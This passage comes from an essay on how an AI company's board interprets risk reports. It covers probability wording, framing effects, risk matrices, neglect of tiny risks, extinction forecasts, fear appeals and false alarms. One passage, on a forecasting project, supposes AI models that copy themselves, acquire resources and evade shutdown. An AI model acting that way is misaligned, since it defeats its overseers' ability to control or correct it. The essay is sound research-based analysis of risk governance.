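*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reports two experiments in which verbal probabilities made an implied recommendation clearer, while numerical ones made the probability itself clearer. For example, "an attack is unlikely" sounds like advice to go ahead, and "there is some chance of an attack" sounds like advice to be careful, though both could describe a 1.5% risk. Managers who want to recommend a release can do so openly and give the number separately.

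### Saying how solid the number is

A board can't tell from a single percentage whether the evidence is good, whether the experts agree, or whether it would learn anything by waiting. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, tested whether decision-makers can use all this information at once. They gave 223 officials at the National War College three cases, each with a probability and one sentence on these three points, and varied each item independently.

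More favourable probabilities, less disagreement among analysts and a smaller chance of learning more each increased the officials' support for acting. The effect of better evidence narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. When analysts said that further investigation could change their estimate substantially, average support for delay was above 5 on the seven-point scale, whether or not the analysts agreed with one another. When they expected to learn little, average support for delay was 5.01 if they disagreed and 4.31 if they didn't.

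That is a sensible way to use the information, and a board deciding on a release needs the same facts. If three more months of testing could move an estimate from 1.5% to either 0.2% or 5%, the delay may be worthwhile even if the engineers can fix nothing in the meantime. The board paper could include this in a single sentence.

### Gains and losses

Even when a risk is given in exact numbers, the wording can change what people choose. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) describes the classic test, in which students chose between programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and one with a one-third chance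 that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The two pairs of programmes have the same outcomes, but 72% of the first group chose the certain option, compared with 22% of the second. People tended to avoid the gamble when the outcomes were described as lives saved and to take it when they were described as deaths.

One objection is that the descriptions may not mean the same thing to readers. Ho and colleagues note that people can take a plain number to mean "at least" that number. Someone who reads one version as "at least 200 people will be saved" and the other as "at least 400 will die" has good reason to choose differently.

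The typical effect is also much smaller than in the famous example. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis, *The Influence of Framing on Risky Decisions*, pooled 230 results from 136 papers and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, roughly equivalent to 43% of one group and 57% of the other taking the gamble. Steiger and Kühberger reanalysed the same data in 2018 with a method that corrects for the tendency to publish only positive results, and found a larger effect of 0.52.

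Expertise doesn't seem to give much protection against framing effects. McNeil and colleagues, in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (1982), asked doctors, business students and patients to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offered better long-term survival but carried a 10% risk of death around the operation. When the figures gave the proportion of patients who survived, 18% of participants preferred radiation. When they gave the proportion who died, 44% did, and the doctors were as susceptible to the change in wording as the patients.

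The surgery figures closely resemble the board paper that gives a 98.5% chance of no major attack, so a similar effect on directors is plausible. The disease problem is a poorer match because its gamble had a one-third chance of success, whereas the board faces a 1.5% chance of disaster, and people often treat very small probabilities differently. Directors who focus on the certain loss of $200 million from a delay might still be tempted to gamble on a release. Numerical format can also matter, since people give far lower estimates of the chance of human extinction in odds than in percentages.

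### Risk matrices

Many boards see their company's risks on a risk matrix, a grid that sorts them into bands of likelihood and severity, usually coloured from green to red. The matrix fits on one page, but it can rank risks in the wrong order. Cox proves this in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), and the simplest version of the proof uses a matrix with only four cells.

Suppose the company calls a likelihood high if it is above 50%, and a loss high if it is above $10 billion. A risk that is low on both counts is green, one that is high on one count is amber, and one that is high on both is red. Consider two risks:

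- A 10% chance of losing $13 billion is amber, because the loss is high. The expected loss is 0.10 × 13, or $1.3 billion.
- A 37.5% chance of losing $7.5 billion is green, because both figures are low. The expected loss is 0.375 × 7.5, or about $2.8 billion.

The green risk is more than twice as large as the amber one. Mistakes like this are most common when more severe events are less likely, as is often the case in practice. Adding cells to the matrix reduces the errors but doesn't remove them. Cox calculates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

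A $13 billion loss might bankrupt the company, so a director could fairly rank it first even if its expected value alone wouldn't justify that. But the matrix would also rank it first if the chance were 0.1% and the expected loss only $13 million. For catastrophic AI risks, the outer bands are the main problem. If the lowest band of likelihood is "below 5%" and the highest band of severity is "above $10 billion", then a 4% chance of a $12 billion lawsuit falls in the same cell as a 0.01% chance of human extinction.

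Sutherland and colleagues also tested the design of risk matrices in two randomized online experiments with 2,699 people in all (*How People Understand Risk Matrices, and How Matrix Design Can Improve Their Use*, 2022). People did not always understand risks better from a matrix than from plain text. Labels helped when they made clear that each step up the scale multiplied the likelihood or severity instead of adding a fixed amount. But better understanding did not change how people chose to reduce risk. They still preferred to reduce an event's impact rather than its likelihood.

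Colours may have a more direct effect on spending. Proto and colleagues (2023), in *Do Colored Cells in Risk Matrices Affect Decision-Making and Risk Perception?*, found preliminary evidence that people value a risk reduction more if it moves the risk across a colour boundary, say from red to amber, than if the risk stays within one colour. A manager could exploit this by proposing measures that change a risk's colour. The effect was stronger in, or limited to, people who were good with numbers, as many directors presumably are.

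### How far the results apply to directors

Few experiments have used serving directors, and most of those did not test how a report is worded. Rose and colleagues (2014), in *Will Disclosure of Friendship Ties between Directors and CEOs Yield Perverse Effects?*, gave experienced directors a case in which cutting research spending would help the chief executive earn a bonus. Directors who were told to imagine a friendship with the chief executive were more willing to approve cuts, and more willing still if the company had disclosed the friendship. So researchers can recruit directors for experiments, and could give them two differently worded versions of a board paper.

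Until someone runs these experiments on directors, the findings on verbal probabilities are the safest to apply to them. The misreadings appear in many languages and among analysts and surgeons as well as the public, and there is no obvious reason why directors would understand "unlikely" more consistently. Framing effects probably apply in part, since doctors show them in their own field. It is less certain that numbers would make directors more cautious, because that effect varied even between two groups of military officials.

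These effects will probably differ in size in a boardroom. Friedman and Zeckhauser warn that survey experiments can't reproduce the mix of cues and pressures in a real decision. Participants have nothing at stake and usually read a few paragraphs alone, whereas directors have reputations and sometimes shares to protect, and they read long papers in which one phrase may get lost.

Directors can also question the people who wrote the paper. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe how President Obama asked advisers for the probability that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95%, and the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60%. When Obama asked why they differed, Morell explained that the counterterrorism team was confident after its recent successes, whereas he remembered how wrong the agency had been about Iraq's weapons.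 Participants in the experiments could not ask such questions. The experiments therefore probably overstate how much a single word or frame would affect a board that discusses a paper with its authors, and are more realistic for one that approves the paper without discussion.

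## Experiments on very small chances of very large losses

Most of the experiments on wording used chances between about 10% and 90%. A board that oversees catastrophic AI risks has to judge chances of 1%, 0.01% or less, and people respond to those much more erratically. Many ignore such a risk altogether, while others pay many times the expected loss to avoid it.

### Ignoring the risk or overpaying

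Insurance is a convenient test because what people pay can be compared with a fair price, the expected loss. *High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2002), a review of the field, cites an experiment in which people bid real money to insure themselves against losing $4. The average bid was close to the expected loss at every probability except the lowest, 1%. At that probability the insurance was worth four cents, and some people bid nothing while others bid far more than four cents. The researchers then raised the loss to $40 and had people play 50 rounds, but bids remained split in the same way.

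If directors split in the same way, the board's decision on a safety measure could depend on which group had the majority and only slightly on the size of the risk.

The split also appears with larger stakes and smaller probabilities. In *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012) gave some people exact probabilities and others ambiguous ones. When the probabilities were ambiguous, fewer people refused to pay anything for protection, and those who did pay offered more. Making the ambiguous probability 1,000 times higher had almost no effect on what people would pay. Worry mattered much more than how probable they thought the loss was. In *Low-probability insurance decisions*, Schade, Kunreuther and Kaas (2002) had also found that concern predicted whether someone would ignore the risk or overpay, while probability judgments did not.

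Worry is sometimes more closely tied to probability. Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther (2002), in *Determinants of priority for risk reduction*, compared experts with other people and found that worry largely explained how much action each person wanted, and that it depended largely on how probable the person thought the harm was. Perhaps people's worry depends more on the probabilities they estimate themselves than on those an experimenter gives them. If so, a number in a board paper may have little effect on directors until they have some reason to believe it.

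Paying nothing for insurance can also be sensible. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, propose that people skip insurance when the effort of finding out a rare event's true probability seems to outweigh the likely benefit. A board has staff to make that effort, so it has less excuse for ignoring a rare risk. It also decides for many more people. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, points out that one person may do well to ignore a risk of 1 in 500,000, but regulators should not if 200 million people face it, since that would mean about 400 victims. A popular chatbot has more than 200 million users.

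However, another team of researchers found that people bought more insurance against rarer losses when the expected loss was kept constant, so that rarer losses were also larger. Participants could lose at most $60, which they had earned in a quiz. So people don't always neglect rare disasters, and those who go without flood insurance may have other reasons.

### Telling one small chance from another

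A director who takes a small risk seriously still has to judge how small it is. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) gave each person one figure for the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant: 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. Sunstein reports that the average insurance premium people would pay did not differ between the three risks. A single tiny number means little to most people. The researchers concluded that readers need fairly detailed comparisons with other risks, some more likely and some less, before they can judge the difference.

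Seeing two risk figures together helps people judge them in proportion, but only somewhat. Sunstein cites a study of road injuries in which people would pay 20% more to reduce a risk by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000. A proportional payment would have been three times as much.

Stating a risk over a longer period sometimes makes it easier to grasp. According to Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, managers take earthquakes more seriously if they hear that a plant has a 1 in 5 chance of one during its 25-year life than if they hear 1 in 100 a year. The two figures are roughly equivalent, since 1 − 0.99²⁵ is about 22%. The right period depends on the decision. The longer one suits a decision about a new plant, which will stand for 25 years. A board that is approving one model needs to know the risk from that model, but if it approves 20 models, each with a 0.1% chance of disaster, the chance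 of at least one disaster is about 2%, and the board should see that figure too.

In a study of risky management decisions described by Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, only 22% of participants sought any information about probabilities. When the researchers gave another group precise probabilities, fewer than 20% mentioned probability as they thought aloud. The decisions were hypothetical, and directors may be more thorough, but a manager who leaves the probability out of a board paper can't count on someone asking for it.

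### Fear, and the number of lives

Probability neglect is Sunstein's term for the tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be and give too little weight to how likely it is. Fear seems to make this worse. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) describes a study by Rottenstreich and Hsee in which people imagined an experiment with some chance of a painful but not dangerous electric shock. The median person would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the penalty was losing $20 instead, the median person would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance and $18 to avoid a 99% chance.

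The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people can easily work out 1% or 99% of $20, but few know offhand what avoiding a shock is worth to them. Sunstein and Zeckhauser's experiment avoids this problem by keeping the harm the same and changing only its description. They asked Harvard law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. With a plain description, the average fell from $241 for a risk of 1 in 100,000 to $59 for 1 in a million, so a tenfold drop in risk reduced the payment only about fourfold. With the cancer described as "very gruesome and intensely painful", the average fell only from $250 to $211. Some of the groups had fewer than 20 students, so these figures are rough.

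Anger may work the same way. Sunstein and Zeckhauser cite a study in which people felt far more threatened by nuclear waste than by radon, a natural radioactive gas, when both posed the same risk. This outrage had almost as large an effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. They also cite evidence that discussing a tiny risk makes people more concerned even if most of the discussion is credible reassurance, probably because talking about the harm helps them picture it. An hour spent discussing human extinction might therefore leave directors more worried, whatever the safety team reports.

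People also respond weakly to the size of a harm. The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to value airport equipment that would save 150 lives, and asked other groups to value equipment that would save between 85% and 98% of 150 lives. Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues recount that people valued every proportion above 90% more highly than saving all 150. A 98% success rate sounds excellent, but 150 lives is hard to judge without a comparison.

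In another experiment, people chose between gambles with chances as low as 1 in 10,000 of losing all their points and their cash bonus. They mostly failed to distinguish between the tiny probabilities, and the size of the loss made no difference. They avoided the risk of ruin if only one option carried it, but gambled heavily if both did. Management can easily convince a board that both options carry such a risk by arguing that delay is dangerous too, because a less careful rival will release first. The argument may be correct, but directors who accept it may become more willing to gamble than the probabilities justify.

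A tenfold change in probability should matter as much as a tenfold change in the size of the loss. Directors who respond weakly to both kinds of change might feel about the same about a 1% chance of losing $20 billion and a 0.01% chance of human extinction, although the extinction risk is thousands of times worse by almost any estimate.

### What forecasters say about extinction

Even specialists disagreed about such risks in the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) 2022 tournament. From June to October, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and could earn money by persuading others. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 1%, and the median expert at 6%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were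 9% and 20%. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

The format may be partly to blame. Participants who commented on the announcement complained that others wrote hasty notes, and one said they had often waited more than a week for feedback. Another reader noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long taken the risk of extinction seriously.

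A smaller project gave participants a better chance to persuade one another. FRI's research director, Ezra Karger, describes it in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The project brought together 22 people in two groups, one that put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 25% and another that put it at 0.1%. Each person spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the question. Karger thinks they came to understand one another's arguments, but their estimates hardly converged. The researchers also looked for events by 2030 that might settle the disagreement. The best one they found would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

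Some of the dispute is about timing. When the question covered the next 1,000 years and a wider set of disasters, including the death of half of humanity, the worried group said 40% and the sceptics 30%. Both groups would also be alarmed if an independent evaluator concluded that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The sceptics said their estimate would then rise from 0.1% to 1%, but they saw only about a 1% chance of such a finding by 2030, so it did little to close the expected gap between the groups.

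A board that waits for its advisers to agree about the risk of extinction may therefore wait for decades. It can learn more by asking each adviser which test results would change their estimate, and by how much. It could also ask for their estimates of the risks from nuclear war and pandemics. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for those too, so an adviser's figure for AI may partly reflect a general view of how fragile the world is.

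### Percentages and odds

FRI also surveyed 912 members of the public. An account co-written by Bridget Williams describes them as college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States. When FRI asked for the chance of human extinction as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it first showed people examples of very unlikely events and then asked for odds, the median was about 1 in 15 million. The first answer is 750,000 times the second. A board with a decision threshold of 1%, or even 0.01%, would act if it trusted the first answer but not if it trusted the second.

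The design changed both the answer format and whether people saw examples, so it can't show which change mattered. Percentages may draw people towards whole numbers from 1 to 99, so that 1% feels like the smallest reasonable answer. Odds bring to mind lotteries, where 1 in a million is normal. But the examples could have had the same effect without the odds, by suggesting that answers ought to be tiny. Separating these explanations would require four groups: percentages with and without the examples, and odds with and without them. Readers of the announcement suggested something similar, such as giving the lifetime chance of death by lightning as 0.0003%, but disagreed about what it would show.

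The survey does not show which answer was closer to the truth or to what respondents believed. Many respondents may have had no settled belief to report.

The tournament's figures could have the same weakness. Its background material on AI included seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%, which may have influenced what forecasters considered reasonable. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected wording to affect the forecasters less than the public, because the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that even a small fraction of it would matter. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold, their 1% would become 1 in 100,000.

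FRI already had a project on low probabilities when it announced the results in 2023. A year later Karger still said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and in 2025 the institute listed better methods among its planned work. Meanwhile, a board can ask its advisers for the same estimate as a percentage and, several weeks apart, as a "1 in X" chance. If an adviser says 2% in March and 1 in 100,000 in May, the directors know not to rely on either figure.

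### How good forecasts about AI have been

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are easier to check, and many of them have been too low. In October 2026, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

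The largest forecasting error was about unsolved mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

Todd argued in 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and so has some stake in finding that sceptics were wrong. But the scoring also covers Todd's own errors. Of five formal forecasts, three were on course to fall within Todd's range, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. Five forecasts are too few to show whether such ranges are calibrated, especially when a single surprise, such as faster overall progress, can make several forecasts wrong at once.

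Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts with results at the end of that year. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, which tests hacking skills, one of the abilities that boards most need to know about before a release. The forecast there was 20 percentage points too low.

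In FRI's scoring of the 2022 tournament, forecasters also underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The same forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than there turned out to be. A board should therefore adjust for underestimates of AI progress in particular, most of all in forecasts made several years ahead.

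It is tempting to go further and conclude that people who underestimated AI's abilities have also underestimated the danger. If catastrophe requires very powerful AI, then

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe, given powerful AI)

Todd's scoring is relevant to the first factor, the chance that powerful AI is developed. The two groups in FRI's smaller project already agreed about this, with the sceptics giving powerful AI by 2100 a 90% chance and the worried group 88%. Dividing their estimates of catastrophe by these figures gives a second factor of about 0.1% for the sceptics and 28% for the worried group. They disagree almost entirely about what happens once such AI exists, which no benchmark measures.

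If very powerful AI arrives earlier, there is more time for something to go wrong this century. When superforecasters in the tournament assumed that it would arrive by 2070, their estimate of extinction from AI more than quadrupled, to about 1%. So fast progress is a good reason to raise the lowest estimates, but it doesn't bring them near 25%. Although most forecasters misjudged how capable AI would become, Todd also notes that they were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output yet.

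### When the loss has no limit

The threshold formula, p* = C/(rL), gave 1% for a $200 million delay that removes the whole risk of a $20 billion loss. If the board instead considers human extinction and values each of eight billion lives at $10 million, the loss is $80 quadrillion and the threshold is 1 in 400 million. Even the survey figure of 1 in 15 million would then justify the delay. If the board also counts everyone who might have lived later, the loss has no obvious limit and the threshold falls towards zero.

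If the loss is infinite, a delay that removes only part of the risk still leaves an infinite expected loss, the same as no delay. The board therefore can't choose between them by comparing expected losses.

Trouble also arises well before infinity, because precautions can cause harm. Let q be the chance of catastrophe that the delay itself adds, perhaps by giving a careless rival the lead. The delay is worthwhile if

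C + ((1 − r)p + q)L < pL

which rearranges to

rp − q > C/L

As L grows, C/L shrinks towards zero and the condition becomes rp > q, so the cost of the delay no longer matters. The board only has to know whether the delay removes more risk than it adds. But that may mean comparing a chance of one in a million with a chance of two in a million, and nobody can measure either.

Some people would still base decisions on very small chances of very large losses. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, a 2022 paper on automated forecasting, quotes Taleb and colleagues' view that "an existential risk needs to be killed in the egg", while that still takes little effort. The paper adds that forecasters have proved useful mainly for events with probabilities of roughly 5% to 95%, and that users may treat a low forecast as no risk and behave more dangerously. Extinction also allows no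 second attempt. Sunstein accepts that people who can't assign probabilities may do well to focus on the worst case. But that advice helps little if extinction is the worst case both for releasing a model and for delaying it.

The main objection is that anyone could then control the board by describing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed robber who promises the victim an astronomical reward for handing over a wallet. The robber can always make the reward big enough to offset how unlikely the promise is to be true. Safety staff who want a halt could do the same with the size of a predicted disaster, and the directors would have no way to check the prediction. The odds survey strengthens this objection because changing the format moved people's answers much further than any argument in the tournament did.

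A board could protect itself by ignoring every risk below some floor, say one in a million, but what it ignored would then depend on how the company divides up its risks. A thousand separate dangers of one in two million each would all fall below the floor, though together they amount to 0.05%. Staff could get a danger past the board by splitting it into smaller ones.

AI is a less exotic case than the philosophers' examples, because many informed people, including most of the AI experts in the tournament, don't think the total risk is tiny. But a single decision may change that risk by only a tiny amount. Suppose the total risk of extinction is 1%, one company's next model accounts for a hundredth of it, and a delay would remove a tenth of that hundredth. The delay would then reduce the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. At $10 million a life, this is worth $800 billion, or 4,000 times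 what the delay costs. Directors who accept this valuation could still favour delay if the probability were a thousand times smaller, unless they think delay would add about as much risk as it removes.

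## Experiments and field data on alarm and repeated warnings

Many people ignore small chances of disaster, so safety staff may be tempted to frighten a board into taking one seriously. This might correct for the directors' neglect, but it might also push them into needless delays or teach them to stop listening. Psychologists have tested frightening messages for decades, mostly about health, and weather researchers have studied how people respond to warnings that usually turn out to be false.

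### When frightening messages persuade

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. The studies compared people who got a frightening message with people who got a milder one or none, and measured how closely their attitudes, intentions or behaviour matched what the message recommended. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person who got the frightening message was more in line with its recommendation than about 61% of the comparison group. In the 71 samples where researchers also measured fear, it rose by one standard deviation, a much larger effect than the one on attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

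The warnings worked about twice as well when they assured people that they could act against the danger, or that acting would help. The average effect was 0.43 with such a statement and 0.21 without. A board paper that warns of an attack should therefore propose a measure that the directors can approve, with evidence that it would work. A rational board needs that evidence anyway to estimate r, the share of the risk that the precaution removes.

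Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, are more sceptical. They accepted only studies that varied the threat and the advice independently and measured what people did, and just six qualified. In those six, a stronger threat changed behaviour only if people also had good reason to think they could protect themselves. The two reviews disagree about whether fear without a remedy does a little good or none, but a board paper should include the remedy in either case.

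Increasing fear beyond a moderate level seems to achieve little. In 21 samples that compared at least three levels of fear, strong messages did no better than moderate ones, though the estimate was imprecise enough to allow for a modest benefit or a modest harm. This evidence gives a safety team no reason to write "the most powerful weapon they have ever held" when "a serious weapon" would do.

Fear also worked better at getting people to do something once, such as get vaccinated (0.43), than at getting them to keep doing something, such as exercise (0.21). If boards respond similarly, alarm will be more useful for delaying one release than for keeping a safety team well funded year after year.

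Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired on average, though some individual studies have found that they did. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes a study by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, strengthened people's belief in a false link between vaccines and autism.

In all these studies a message counts as effective if people move towards its recommendation, whether or not the recommendation is wise. A board paper that exaggerated a 0.1% risk and got a release delayed would count as a success. A safety team can learn from this research how to win a vote, but almost nothing about whether directors end up as worried as the evidence warrants.

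### Talking about a danger and working on it

Frightened people may share information about a risk without doing much else about it. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 kinds of climate message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Participants could then offer to share climate information on social media and do up to eight pages of a tedious number-sorting task. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed.

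The message designed to arouse negative emotions raised willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other message. But people who received it appeared to plant fewer trees than the control group. The message also reduced support for climate policies among people who already doubted climate change.

The messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest to get through, so participants may simply have run out of patience. Some of the negative effects remained after the researchers adjusted for time, but that analysis was exploratory.

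There is little evidence on whether alarming messages lead people to make a real effort. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and includes only one study that recorded whether people got vaccinated. In that study, the frightening material made no difference to whether they did. By analogy, a director who reads an alarming board paper might talk about AI risk at every opportunity and still not read the test results. But voting for a delay takes little effort, so alarm could still change the director's vote.

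### The arithmetic of alarms

Boards will also hear alarms that come from tests and owe nothing to anyone's choice of words. Most of these will be false, even if the test is good. Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 model releases are seriously flawed. A test catches 95% of the flawed models but also flags 5% of the sound ones. On average, it raises

0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 995 = 4.75 + 49.75 = 54.5 alarms

Of the 54.5 models that the test flags on average, 4.75 are flawed, so the chance that a flagged model is flawed is 8.7%. People often expect a figure near 95%, because they confuse this chance with the share of flawed models that the test flags.

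An alarm that is wrong more than nine times in ten can still be worth acting on. In the earlier example, a delay costs $200 million and removes the whole risk of a $20 billion loss, so it is worthwhile if the probability of that loss is above 1%. For a flagged model, the probability is 8.7%. The table compares four policies over 1,000 releases. Under the last policy, the company runs a second, independent test of equal accuracy on every model that the first test flags.

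| Policy | Delays | Flawed models released | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release every model | 0 | 5 | $100 billion |
| Delay every model | 1,000 | 0 | $200 billion |
| Delay after any alarm | 54.5 | 0.25 | $15.9 billion |
| Delay only if a second test agrees | 7 | 0.49 | $11.2 billion |

If the second test also flags the model, the chance of a flaw rises to 64%. If the model passes, the chance returns to its starting value of 0.5% and the board can release it. A second test is therefore a good response to an alarm if it takes little time and money and is really independent, because two tests that miss the same flaws are little better than one.

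These results depend on how large a loss the board considers. If it also counts $2 trillion of damage to other people, the threshold for delaying a model falls to about 0.01%. A model that passes the first test still has a 0.026% chance of being flawed, so the board should delay every model until it has a better test, whether or not there has been an alarm.

Directors will have very little chance to learn this from experience. A board that approves four models a year would hear an alarm every four or five years and a correct one about every 50 years, so most directors would never hear a correct alarm during their term. Even if the test works as described, there is a 40% chance that the first ten alarms will all be false.

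### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, and the rate varies from place to place. That variation lets weather researchers test for a "cry wolf" effect, in which people in areas with more false alarms take warnings less seriously.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. With other factors held constant, a tornado was expected to cause 12 to 29% more deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries in an area whose false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. The evidence is strong in that it measures deaths rather than questionnaire answers. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anyone took shelter, and places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier.

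Surveys do measure sheltering, and their results conflict. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people within a month of a warning what they had done. The false-alarm rate in a person's county predicted their response to the warning, but not how common they thought false alarms were. If people had become complacent, it was not because they had kept count of false alarms.

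In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) ran four surveys with 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found no link between a county's false-alarm rate and whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. Residents also overestimated how accurate the warnings were. Trainor and colleagues report that most earlier studies of hurricanes and floods had also found no cry wolf effect.

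This may be partly because people disagree about what a false alarm is. Some of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed counted any storm that differed from the forecast, while others called it a near miss if a tornado changed direction and hit somewhere else. The weather service doesn't announce afterwards which warnings were false. People may also put up with many false alarms if each one only means taking shelter for half an hour. A board that loses $200 million on each false alarm will probably tolerate fewer of them.

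Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting until they are surer, but then they miss more storms. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, forecasters have reduced false alarms this way in recent years and missed more storms, without becoming any more skilful. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and short notice caused about the same number of deaths, so the weather service could not expect to save lives by accepting more of one to reduce the other.

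### False alarms in the laboratory

An experiment can change the false-alarm rate and nothing else. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had students play the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was 20% or more. A computer advised some players to salt at that threshold, and others at 10%, 30% or 40%. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the details of the experiment, including these results for all 60 nights, on 18 of which it froze:

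| Computer advises salting at | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Freezes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 |

The best possible advice was wrong 64% of the time. Raising the threshold to 40% reduced that only to 53%, and increased the number of freezes the computer missed from 2 to 11.

Fewer false alarms did not help the players much. Those who got advice at the 30% threshold, which gave fewer false alarms, made choices with an average expected cost of $1,033 a night, against $1,050 at 20%, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding the probability of freezing to the 20% advice reduced the cost to $991 and made players follow the advice more often. The lowest possible cost was $920. Players followed the advice less at the lowest and highest thresholds, 10% and 40%.

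*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) tests a situation closer to that of a board that hears repeatedly from the same adviser. In each of 100 rounds, students either paid a fixed cost or risked losing 100 tokens. In one version the cost was 75 tokens and the average chance of a loss was 50%, so without further information it was best to take the risk. Paying was better in rounds where the chance was above 75%. Students who got only a recommendation to pay did so 62% of the time, compared with 88% for those who saw the probability and 82% for those who saw both the probability and the recommendation.

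Students who had seen more false alarms were less likely to abandon their usual choice when the forecast called for it. This effect appeared in every group but was larger among students who got recommendations without probabilities. Explaining how the computer arrived at its recommendations did not make up for leaving out the probabilities.

A company that earns its money from new models usually releases them. A safety team that says only "delay" is asking the board to break with that practice, and it loses credibility whenever nothing turns out to be wrong. If the team says "delay, because there is a 9% chance of a serious flaw", the directors have at least heard that the model is probably fine. However, the students had advantages that directors lack. They learned the outcome of every round within seconds, and losses were common.

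### Warnings on screens and in hospitals

People can also stop noticing warnings without deciding that they are unreliable. Psychologists call this habituation, a weakening response to something repeated. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to follow people who saw computer security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition but partly recovered overnight, and it fell less when the warnings changed their appearance. In a three-week field experiment, phone users also grew less likely to heed warnings about what an app could access, but less so when the warnings varied.

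Boards meet every month or quarter, so their attention has much longer to recover. But people learn to overlook a display that doesn't change, such as a risk matrix with the same red square in the same corner at every meeting. A safety team could vary the format, but it would be better to open with what has changed since the last meeting.

Hospital software gives doctors so many warnings that they routinely override them. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, often rightly, because many alerts did not apply to the patient. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians and found that they accepted fewer alerts as they received more, particularly when the alerts were repeats. However, their response to a newly introduced alert did not decline over time. This suggests that boards can absorb new warnings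 better than repeated ones, and that a list of 40 risks may weaken the effect of the most important one.

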